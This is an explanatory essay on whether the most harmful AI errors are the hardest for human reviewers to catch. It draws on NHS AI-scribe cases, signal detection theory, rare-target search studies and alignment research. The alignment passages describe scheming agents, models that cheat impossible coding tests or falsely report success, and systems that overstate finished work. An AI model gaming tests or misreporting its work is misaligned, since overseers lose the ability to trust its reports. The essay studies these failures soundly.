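# Are the most harmful AI errors the hardest for human reviewers to catch?

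## What harm, detection and their correlation mean

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Hospitals expect doctors to review the notes they draft with AI, and software companies expect programmers to review the code they write with AI. How much protection review gives depends on which errors the reviewer finds.

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although no doctor had ever diagnosed him with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, linked the letter to a summary in his medical record by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, likely angina from coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and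 a set of drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". His doctors' practice required a person to check every such document, and a member of staff checked this one. According to the health service's representative, the staff member spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The entry was discovered when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

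Here the reviewer noticed a serious error and it got through anyway. The wider question is whether the AI errors that would do the most harm are also the ones reviewers are least likely to notice in the first place. This correlation is an open hypothesis, and testing it requires careful definitions of harm and of catching an error.

### Potential and realised harm

Potential harm is the damage an error would do if nobody corrected it. Realised harm is the damage an error does after escaping review. In the London case, the realised harm seems to have been an evening's worry and a pointless appointment letter. The potential harm was much larger, since a later doctor might have prescribed treatment based on a false heart condition and a false drug list.

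The hypothesis has to be about potential harm. An error that a reviewer removes does no damage, so every error that did damage must have got past the reviewer. Incident records have a similar bias because they seldom include errors caught in time. Researchers therefore have to grade each error by the harm it could have done, regardless of whether anyone found it.

Researchers measure potential harm with rating scales. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They evaluated 356 of the notes and rated each error they found from 0 to 5 by its potential to harm the patient if left uncorrected, which is very nearly the definition above. But they could rate only the errors they noticed, so the errors hardest to see,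 which matter most for the hypothesis, got no rating.

Ratings of harm are also unreliable. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares an automated judge with a clinical reference standard on the decisions that AI systems made on the way to a diagnosis. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The human annotators also agreed with one another least on harm. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the reference standard. Random disagreement of this kind tends to pull a measured correlation towards zero, so a study that finds no link between harm and detection may have missed one because its harm ratings were poor.

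"Severity" can also refer to how visible an error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers at several levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, and counted how many of these errors AI reviewers detected. Severe errors on such a scale should be easier to find almost by definition, so the result could not count against the hypothesis that the most harmful errors are the hardest to catch. Below, a severe error is one with high potential harm, however visible it is.

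### Catch rates, false alarms and suspicion

The catch rate is the share of errors present that a reviewer finds, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer doesn't find. A single error's catch probability is the chance that a reviewer drawn from some group finds it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false details, and the least experienced one left them in. The error's catch probability was therefore about 83%, a rough estimate from only six physicians.

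The invented splint was a commission, an error that wrongly adds or alters something. An omission leaves out something that should be there, and it can be hard to decide what belongs. The same audit found six omissions in 50 drafts, but 21 of 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those cases also lacked the item missing from the draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the omitted items were not critical to safety.

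An escaped error is one still present after review, and residual harm is the total potential harm of all escaped errors. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error, or an error of a given kind. It affects how many errors there are to catch and may also affect how well people catch them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cancers to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer was rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

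A reviewer who marks everything as wrong catches every error but also raises many false alarms, which are correct outputs, or correct parts of them, marked as wrong. So researchers need to measure both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. They usually do this by mixing planted errors, which are inserted on purpose, with output known to be correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

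Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people search X-rays or luggage scans, can be used to interpret such a pair of numbers. It assumes that every item raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items raise more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, which depends on how far apart the ranges are. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer flags an item. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as independent in theory, so either can change without the other.

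In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and sound items. Write $z(p)$ for the point on a standard bell curve below which a share $p$ of cases fall. Then

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ the criterion. A positive $c$ means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag. The *EduPanel* figures give a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.7, so those experts could tell good from bad moderately well and held back from saying so. At the same sensitivity they could have caught 70% of the planted errors, but only by raising false alarms on roughly 27% of the correct outputs.

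*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports this kind of trade-off in a simulated screening task with fake targets added to make tumours seem more common. Participants found more targets, but in one of the experiments false alarms also rose almost threefold, to 20%, and sensitivity did not improve.

Severe errors could therefore have a low catch rate for two reasons. They might look more like correct work than trivial errors do, which would lower reviewers' sensitivity. Or reviewers might use a stricter criterion, needing more suspicion before they flag a severe error, perhaps because such errors are rare or awkward to flag. Asking reviewers to be more suspicious helps with a strict criterion but does much less for an error that looks exactly like correct work.

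### What the correlation does to residual harm

Pick an error at random from all those present before review. Let $H$ be its potential harm and $D$ its catch probability. If a caught error does no harm, the harm to expect from this one after review is $H(1-D)$. Averaged over all errors, that is

$$E[H(1-D)] = E[H] - E[HD]$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so $E[HD] = E[H]E[D] + \mathrm{Cov}(H,D)$, and substituting gives

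$$E[H(1-D)] = E[H](1-E[D]) - \mathrm{Cov}(H,D)$$

The first term on the right, average harm times the share of errors missed, is the estimate of residual harm one would make from the overall catch rate alone. It is correct if severity makes no difference to detection. Otherwise, the covariance corrects it. A negative covariance means that more harmful errors tend to be less likely to be caught. Because the covariance is subtracted, residual harm is then higher than the estimate. If the covariance is positive, the reviewer misses mostly trivial errors and residual harm is lower.

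In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, 90 have a potential harm of 1 and 10 have a potential harm of 100, for a total of 1,090. In each row below, the reviewer catches 70 of the 100 errors on average.

| Pattern of detection | Minor errors caught | Severe errors caught | Overall catch rate | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity makes no difference | 70% | 70% | 70% | 327 |
| Severe errors are harder to catch | 75% | 25% | 70% | 772.5 |
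| Severe errors are easier to catch | 67% | 97% | 70% | 59.7 |

In the middle row, reviewers miss 22.5 minor errors, which contribute 22.5 units of harm, and 7.5 severe errors, which contribute 750. The formula gives the same total of 772.5. Average harm is 10.9 and the miss rate is 30%, so the first term is 3.27 per error. Subtracting the covariance between harm and detection, which is −4.455, raises the average to 7.725 per error, or 772.5 for the hundred errors.

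The reviewers in the middle and bottom rows both catch 70% of the errors, but the one in the middle row prevents only 29% of the harm, compared with about 95% in the bottom row. The share of harm that gets through is thirteen times larger in the middle row. A manager who saw only the overall catch rate could not tell these reviewers apart.

Even a modest correlation can have this effect. In the middle row, the correlation coefficient between an error's harm and whether the reviewer caught it is only about −0.33, yet residual harm is more than double what it would be with no correlation. Most of this increase comes from the spread of harm. If the ten severe errors each had a harm of 2 instead of 100, the same gap in catch rates would raise residual harm only from 33 to 37.5, which few people would worry about. So the hypothesis matters most in work where a few errors are far more harmful than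 the rest.

The formula also assumes that a caught error gets corrected, which may not happen, as the London case shows. In *EduPanel*, experts gave their own ratings as well as a verdict on the AI's. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, a small difference given how well they told the two apart. Estimates of residual harm should therefore define $D$ as the chance that someone finds the error and fixes it. Studies that count only detections will tend to overstate $D$.

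### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that reviewers miss many errors is about the average catch rate, $E[D]$, and has plenty of support. The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several patients who found errors in AI-written records that a health professional had missed. One of them, a healthcare worker, spotted a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. But reviewers can miss many errors without missing the severe ones more often than the rest.

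The claim that AI errors are harder to catch on average than human ones is separate from the claim that the most harmful AI errors are the hardest to catch. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue for the first claim in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to identify than those in human research, partly because AI systems make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. They worry that an undetected error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system, but they compare AI errors with human errors rather than comparing AI errors by severity.

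The hypothesis is that harmful AI errors are harder to see than harmless AI errors. It concerns $\mathrm{Cov}(H,D)$ among AI errors only, so either it or the claim about authors can be true without the other. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of human errors and 70% of AI errors, whatever the severity. AI errors are then harder to see than human errors, and residual harm in the 100-error example doubles from 163.5 to 327 units, but the hypothesis is false because severity doesn't affect detection. Now suppose reviewers catch 60% of human errors at every severity, and catch AI errors in the pattern of the table's middle row, which averages 70%. AI errors are then easier to see on average, but the hypothesis is true, and they leave 772.5 units of harm compared with 436 for human errors.

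Some anecdotes support the hypothesis that the most harmful errors are the hardest to catch, and others contradict it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition. The error was grave, but the sentence still read normally. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a police report that an AI program drafted after a body camera picked up the sound of a Disney film. No reader would believe that the officer had become a frog, and it is hard to see what harm the claim could do. Both cases fit the hypothesis. The London record does not, because its false diagnoses of heart disease and diabetes were serious errors,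 yet they appeared in a document from "Health City" and the reviewer noticed that something was wrong.

Choosing between such explanations requires data on how harmful each error could be and whether reviewers caught it, including the errors they missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this as future work. One team would have an AI system hide errors in research papers, another would look for them with AI help, and the researchers would catalogue the type and severity of the errors that were missed.

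## Three views of whether serious errors are harder to catch

Until such a catalogue exists, people have to argue from what they know about AI systems and reviewers. Some expect serious errors to be harder to catch than trivial ones, some expect them to be easier, and others expect no fixed relation between how severe an error is and how easily it is caught.

### The case that serious errors are harder to catch

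Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, give the most developed argument for this view. They consider a plan for making very capable AI safe in which human researchers and current AI agents study how to align the next, more capable agent. The researchers and agents then estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability looks high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which joins the research on its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because nobody notices the mistakes in it.

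Some tasks have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Others lack clear criteria, but people still judge them well, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The paper is about a third kind, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. It calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and a safety assessment depends on at least two of them.

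One difficulty is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they test it in artificial situations, or test weaker systems. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the system in real use.

Errors can also arise when someone combines the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and it has a 20% chance of being false, there is a 20% chance that they all fail together. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a case like this. A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, because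 the mistake is in treating them as independent.

Human researchers face these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research should be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that human judges miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a human colleague would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" in an experiment on scheming, which gives the test away to the model under study. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but only after thinking to check the file names.
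- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to go wrong in the same way, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.
- Agents produce a lot of work quickly. Reviewers may have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence has more room for hidden connections.
- A method for aligning systems far beyond human ability might rest on concepts that people can't follow, in which case more careful reading wouldn't reveal a flaw.

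Later work has often corrected scientific errors that reviewers missed. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. They expect it to fail for the alignment of very capable systems, because people may not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until a dangerous system has been released.

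In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues at the Institute, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, a drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the results may mislead, and the more informative test in a patient could kill the patient. A company that wants its AI to make money can move gradually from safe proxies towards real profits, learning at each step. Griffin doubts that alignment research has a similar path.

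This argument supports the hypothesis about severity only if we also assume that the judgements people check least well are the most consequential. That assumption is plausible in alignment research. If an agent's code crashes, somebody notices and loses a few hours. But if an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, all later research that optimises for the measure inherits the flaw, and the final safety assessment may rest on it. Missing feedback strengthens the link between severity and difficulty of detection, because an error that nothing later exposes is less likely to be found and has longer to do damage. Outside alignment research, the assumption needs separate support, because a hospital's gravest errors may well include some that any nurse could check against a chart.

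Some evidence suggests that AI systems already behave worse where checking is weak. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that are larger, more difficult or hard to check with a program. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026 on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often a human reviewer would have missed the cheating or false reports, which the developers evidently noticed in these cases.

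Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, and that misalignment in current models is often visible because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They are mainly forecasting what will happen when agents take on work that is harder to verify.

One reader of the paper's forum version objected that the paper overemphasized false confidence. The reader expected people to notice some bad AI-written research, realize there is more they can't identify, and give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be lost productivity. This is a good point about harm, since an error does less damage when people rely on it less. But discounting every paper equally doesn't help anyone catch more errors or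 tell the disastrous paper from the rest.

Another reader, who works on verifying AI that operates in the physical world, thought part of the problem was easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and turn many of the failures they find into routine checks. The same reader accepted that this does not help with the problem of correlated evidence. A third reply gave an example from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. The combined position was catastrophically wrong even though each model was right on its own terms.

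Other researchers are more hopeful about checking alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith points out that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though he expects some other kinds to be harder to evaluate. Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it is in their own field. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. A comment under his post replies that a research project involves small judgements throughout, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that double-checking them all would be impractical.

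People also disagree about how much feedback is missing. A comment under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that existing systems already provide evidence on the difficult questions, since they turned out more human-like than some people had predicted before 2020. Some alignment work also has a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The study used benchmarks, rather than a human reader, to judge whether a method worked. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Somebody still had to choose a good set of measures, which is the sort of judgement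 that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### The case that serious errors are easier to catch

A big mistake tends to conflict with more of what the reviewer already knows, so the reviewer has more chances to notice it. Suppose an AI system drafts a company's accounts. If it rounds one figure wrongly, the total may be off by a pound, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice. If it adds a zero to the year's revenue, then the profit, the tax bill and the comparison with last year will all look wrong.

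*Tools Fail* (2024) examines this idea with language models that receive wrong arithmetic answers from a faulty tool. It tests whether mistakes become obvious past a certain size, under the hypothesis that smaller deviations from the right answer are less noticeable. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports a similar pattern with errors in scientific papers. Almost every AI reviewer detected more errors, on average, as the errors went from subtle to blatant, although the strongest systems already found 57–73% of the subtlest ones. Both papers study AI checkers and grade errors by size or obviousness, so they provide only indirect evidence about harm.

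The other half of the case is about effort, and *Raising the Stakes* (2025) lays out the reasoning for people who make decisions with AI help. When a mistake matters, people are more motivated to think hard, which should make them more critical of the AI and better at finding its errors. For an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, the researchers therefore predicted that people facing higher stakes would be more accurate, take longer, trust the AI less and follow its bad advice less often. A rational checker would also spend more time wherever a missed error would do more harm.

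This kind of motivation depends on knowing where serious errors are likely to be. A doctor knows before reading a note that the drug list matters more than the greeting, so she can read the list more carefully, though she will then find more of its trivial errors as well as its dangerous ones. Extra care can make serious errors easier to catch across a set of documents when some are clearly more important than others. It helps less within a single paragraph, where reviewers don't know which sentence contains the serious error until they find it.

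Rules on human oversight rely on a similar view. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, with measures in proportion to the risk. When such a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also mentions automation bias, so its drafters didn't assume that reviewers would always pay attention.

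Defenders of risk-based review need only claim that extra effort finds more errors, not that serious errors stand out by themselves. If one reviewer catches half of all errors, whatever their severity, two who work independently catch 75%. An office that sends only its high-stakes documents to a second reviewer will catch 75% of the errors in those documents and 50% elsewhere. This policy makes serious errors easier to catch to the extent that they occur in the high-stakes documents. The gain is smaller if both reviewers overlook the same errors.

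Evidence on reviewers' effort is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on whether people question and check false answers from AI advisers that organisations provide. Only a smaller set of studies tests whether people scrutinise an answer more when they recognise its subject as high-stakes or error-prone. The review found more reliable effects from features that make an answer easier to verify. Telling people where a particular AI system tends to fail also showed promise, improving their checking in three domains. A motivated reviewer may therefore still do badly if checking is slow or she doesn't know where to look.

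AI advice may reduce reviewers' doubts even when the stakes are high. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice suspend judgement less often, even when the advice is wrong. In one experiment that varied the stakes, the effect of AI advice on suspending judgement did not differ significantly between stakes levels (p = 0.312), although its effect on confidence did (p = 0.006). The non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from higher stakes, and how often people suspend judgement is only a rough guide to whether a reviewer would find an error.

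### The case that there is no general rule

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, distinguishes AI mistakes from human ones. People go wrong at the edges of their knowledge, one calculus mistake suggests others will follow, and someone out of their depth will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders say that language models spread their mistakes more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They add that models sound just as confident when they are wrong.

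Weirdness can make an error either easier or harder to catch. Readers will easily reject an absurd claim like the one about cabbages. But reviewers who can't rely on hesitation or earlier mistakes as a warning have to check everything with equal care, which few people can do for long. Neither effect depends on how much harm the error would do, so a dangerous weird error could be as obvious as a trivial one, or it could be missed because the reviewer skimmed that paragraph.

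Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, so that existing safeguards against human error would work on them. Bowkis and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is risky, because the mistakes people find natural include the ones they habitually overlook.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured one kind of unpredictability. Their work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divides a model's error into two parts:

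$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. A model that names the same wrong drug every time has high bias, while one that names a different wrong drug each time has high variance. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures are purely random.

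Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were current in summer 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were equally or more incoherent. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

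If serious AI failures resemble accidents, luck may determine whether a given error is harmless or serious, and severity would then reveal little about how easy the error is to see. This is an inference from the work of Hägele and colleagues, who didn't measure harm or how well people detect errors. They also needed tasks with well-defined right answers, which excludes most of the judgement-heavy research that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

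Hägele and colleagues' results suggest a way to catch errors that vary from run to run. A reviewer can run the same task several times and look for disagreement, and combining the answers reduces the variance. Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. It also can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, so it would catch a disastrous random error more easily than a mild but consistent one. Detection by this method therefore depends on whether an error varies between runs rather than on how severe it is.

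Whether serious errors are harder to catch can also depend on what the software displays. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) uses the example of a spam filter. If the filter lets an advertisement through, the user sees it and deletes it. If the filter hides a real message, which might be a job offer, the user has no sign that anything is missing. The worse error is harder to catch here only because of the design. A daily list of hidden messages would make that error much easier to catch without changing how much harm it could do.

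Engineers have long rated the severity of a failure separately from how hard it is to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the late 1940s, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail. In the common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency, and how hard it is to detect before it does damage, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The scores below are invented for a car factory.

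| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fluid leaks and a warning light comes on | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| A crack forms inside a brake part | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| A hidden panel has the wrong coating | 2 | 3 | 9 | 54 |

Two of these failures are equally severe and differ only in how easy they are to notice. The product of the scores corresponds to residual harm, but it is only a rough guide to priority, because the scores are judgements and a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Scoring severity and detection separately also doesn't show that they are unrelated, and a team that scored a thousand failures this way might well find a correlation.

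*AI Mismatches* (2025) applies similar thinking to AI products that are still being planned. It calls for a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk when errors would be severe and hard to detect. Developers may not need to do anything when errors would be mild and easy to detect, as in some creative tools. This advice would make little sense unless some severe errors were hard to detect and others easy.

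### How records can produce a false pattern

A log of past errors might not settle the matter. Suppose that AI output contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless errors, and that reviewers catch half of each, so severity has no effect on detection. Suppose also that an error enters the log only if a reviewer catches it or it does harm.

| | Errors present | Caught | Escaped | Entered in the log | Catch rate in the log |
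|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Harmless errors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

All the harmful errors reach the log, either because a reviewer caught them or because they hurt somebody. The 50 harmless errors that reviewers miss are never recorded. The log therefore makes it look as if reviewers catch every harmless error and miss half of the harmful ones, when they actually miss half of each. The correlation between harm and detection is zero among all 200 errors but −0.5 among the 150 in the log. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, a false correlation that comes from how cases get into a sample.

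The log can even show the reverse of the real relationship. If reviewers caught 80% of the harmful errors and 50% of the harmless ones, the log would show catch rates of 80% and 100%, so harmful errors would look harder to catch when they were actually easier.

Real records are messier, because people often fail to trace harm back to the error that caused it. Let $D$ be the true catch rate for harmful errors and $r$ the share of escaped harmful errors that somebody later identifies. The catch rate in the log is then

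$$\frac{D}{D + r(1-D)}$$

With $D$ at 50% and $r$ at 20%, the logged catch rate is 83%. The false difference between harmful and harmless errors shrinks, but the log now also greatly overstates how well reviewers catch harmful errors. If the nurse in the London case hadn't asked a question, nobody would have recorded the false diagnosis as an escaped error.

People's memories probably work in a similar way, since reviewers rarely find out about the harmless mistakes they missed. This may partly explain why people think the worst errors are the ones that get through. Studies that plant errors avoid the problem because the researchers know about all of them from the start.

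### Where the views part

The views disagree about rarity. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. If this effect carries over to reviewing AI output, and serious errors are rarer than trivial ones, serious errors will be harder to catch even if they look no different. Those who expect reviewers to pay closer attention when the stakes are high would say that motivation can make up for rarity. To test this, researchers have to show people the same errors at different frequencies, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with cancers, and also vary the consequences of missing one.

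The views also differ on whether harmful errors look more unusual than harmless ones. An extra zero in a company's revenue looks unusual, but the missing word "null" in the multiple sclerosis result did not. A useful study would separately rate how unexpected each error looks to a reviewer and how much harm it could do, then test whether the two ratings are correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave behind the errors that people miss. This would lower the catch rate for both trivial and serious errors, unless training removes one kind faster than the other. It might remove serious errors faster, because the people who grade a model's answers presumably penalise serious errors heavily when they see them. A study could test this by comparing the same model's errors before and after training, sorted by severity.

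Measuring how strongly the severity of errors correlates with the difficulty of catching them could settle more than any of these arguments, but one study can't settle the general question. Even if the correlation is strong in one task, there may be no general rule. To refute the view that there is none, the correlation would have to keep the same sign across many different tasks. Results from medicine or code review also wouldn't test the part of Bowkis and colleagues' forecast about research that people may be unable to evaluate at all. As a substitute for such research, they propose studying tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that the experts' verdicts show which errors the non-experts missed.

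## Whether reviewers miss errors because they are rare

Reviewers might miss severe errors simply because those errors are rare. For this to be true, AI systems must make severe errors less often than mild ones, and people must be more likely to miss things that are rare.

### How often AI systems make severe errors

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 10,000 questions each. Other AI models graded the answers by how bad their errors were, and three human experts graded a sample of 519. A score of 0 means a correct answer. Scores up to 1 are for imprecision that keeps the gist, scores around 2 for moderate factual errors, scores around 3 for errors that would mislead a typical reader, and scores near 4 for made-up claims stated with confidence.

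Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, and Wang borrowed the formula that seismologists use for them:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with severity $m$ or more, $a$ reflects how many errors there are overall, and $b$ is how fast the number falls as severity rises, with each extra point dividing it by $10^b$. With the AI graders' scores, $b$ ran from 0.57 to 1.31, so each extra point made errors about 4 to 20 times rarer, depending on the model. The fit covers only errors above a minimum severity, which Wang chose separately for each model.

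On factual questions, severe errors seem to be rarer than mild ones, but a model's error rate doesn't show how much rarer. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the answers wrong, but each extra point of severity cut the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. Wang also tried to predict each model's worst errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The predictions ranked the models only roughly (a correlation of 0.44, short of the planned 0.75) and were too low for 17 of the 21 models. A reviewer who sees few errors in easy work therefore can't conclude much about the number of severe errors in hard work.

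Better models may also make severe errors less rare compared with mild ones. Among models of the standard "dense" design, larger ones made fewer small slips, but a larger share of their serious errors were outright fabrications. In the human grades of 11 such models, the correlation between size and $b$ was −0.86. This finding is fragile. With a fixed minimum severity, the correlation in the AI grades had the opposite sign, and after the nine severity levels were merged into five, the ranking of models bore almost no relation to the original.

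Wang's scale also measures how false an answer is, not how much harm it could do. An invented quotation in a school essay would score near 4, while a drug dose with a misplaced decimal point might score 2. Some of the questions were designed to provoke confidently invented answers, so the counts don't show how often a reviewer would see a severe error in ordinary work.

The results are different for document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, and then reverse each edit. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for each field scored the result against the original, so that changing 200 grams of butter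 to 800 lowered the score a lot, while reordering the ingredients didn't affect it.

After 20 edits, three of that spring's frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "sparse but severe". If that is the usual pattern in editing, reviewers face a few mostly grave mistakes rather than many trivial ones with an occasional grave one. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned it essentially intact.

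How rare the damage is also depends on when the reviewer looks. After two edits, the three best models still scored between 94 and 97 out of 100, so a reviewer who checks every edit is often looking for something small in a mostly sound document. By the twentieth edit, more than 80% of model and field combinations scored 80 or below, so a reviewer who checks only the final document is probably reading one with serious damage.

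### What happens when targets become rare

Most evidence that rarity lowers the catch rate comes from visual search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But rarity doesn't necessarily increase the number of errors that escape. In this experiment, the number of missed tools fell from 3.5 per 100 images to 0.3, because there were far fewer to miss.

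Wolfe and a larger group found the same effect with simulated baggage images and tried seven ways to reduce it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also raised false alarms.

Professionals show the effect too. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment with newly trained airport screeners. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Practice might explain part of this, since the set with many objects came late. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's study of radiologists is better evidence, because the radiologists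 missed more of the same cancers when cancer was rare.

Laboratory experiments seldom use targets as rare as the ones that matter in practice. Screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. To study rarer targets, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags for contraband. Across millions of searches, the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

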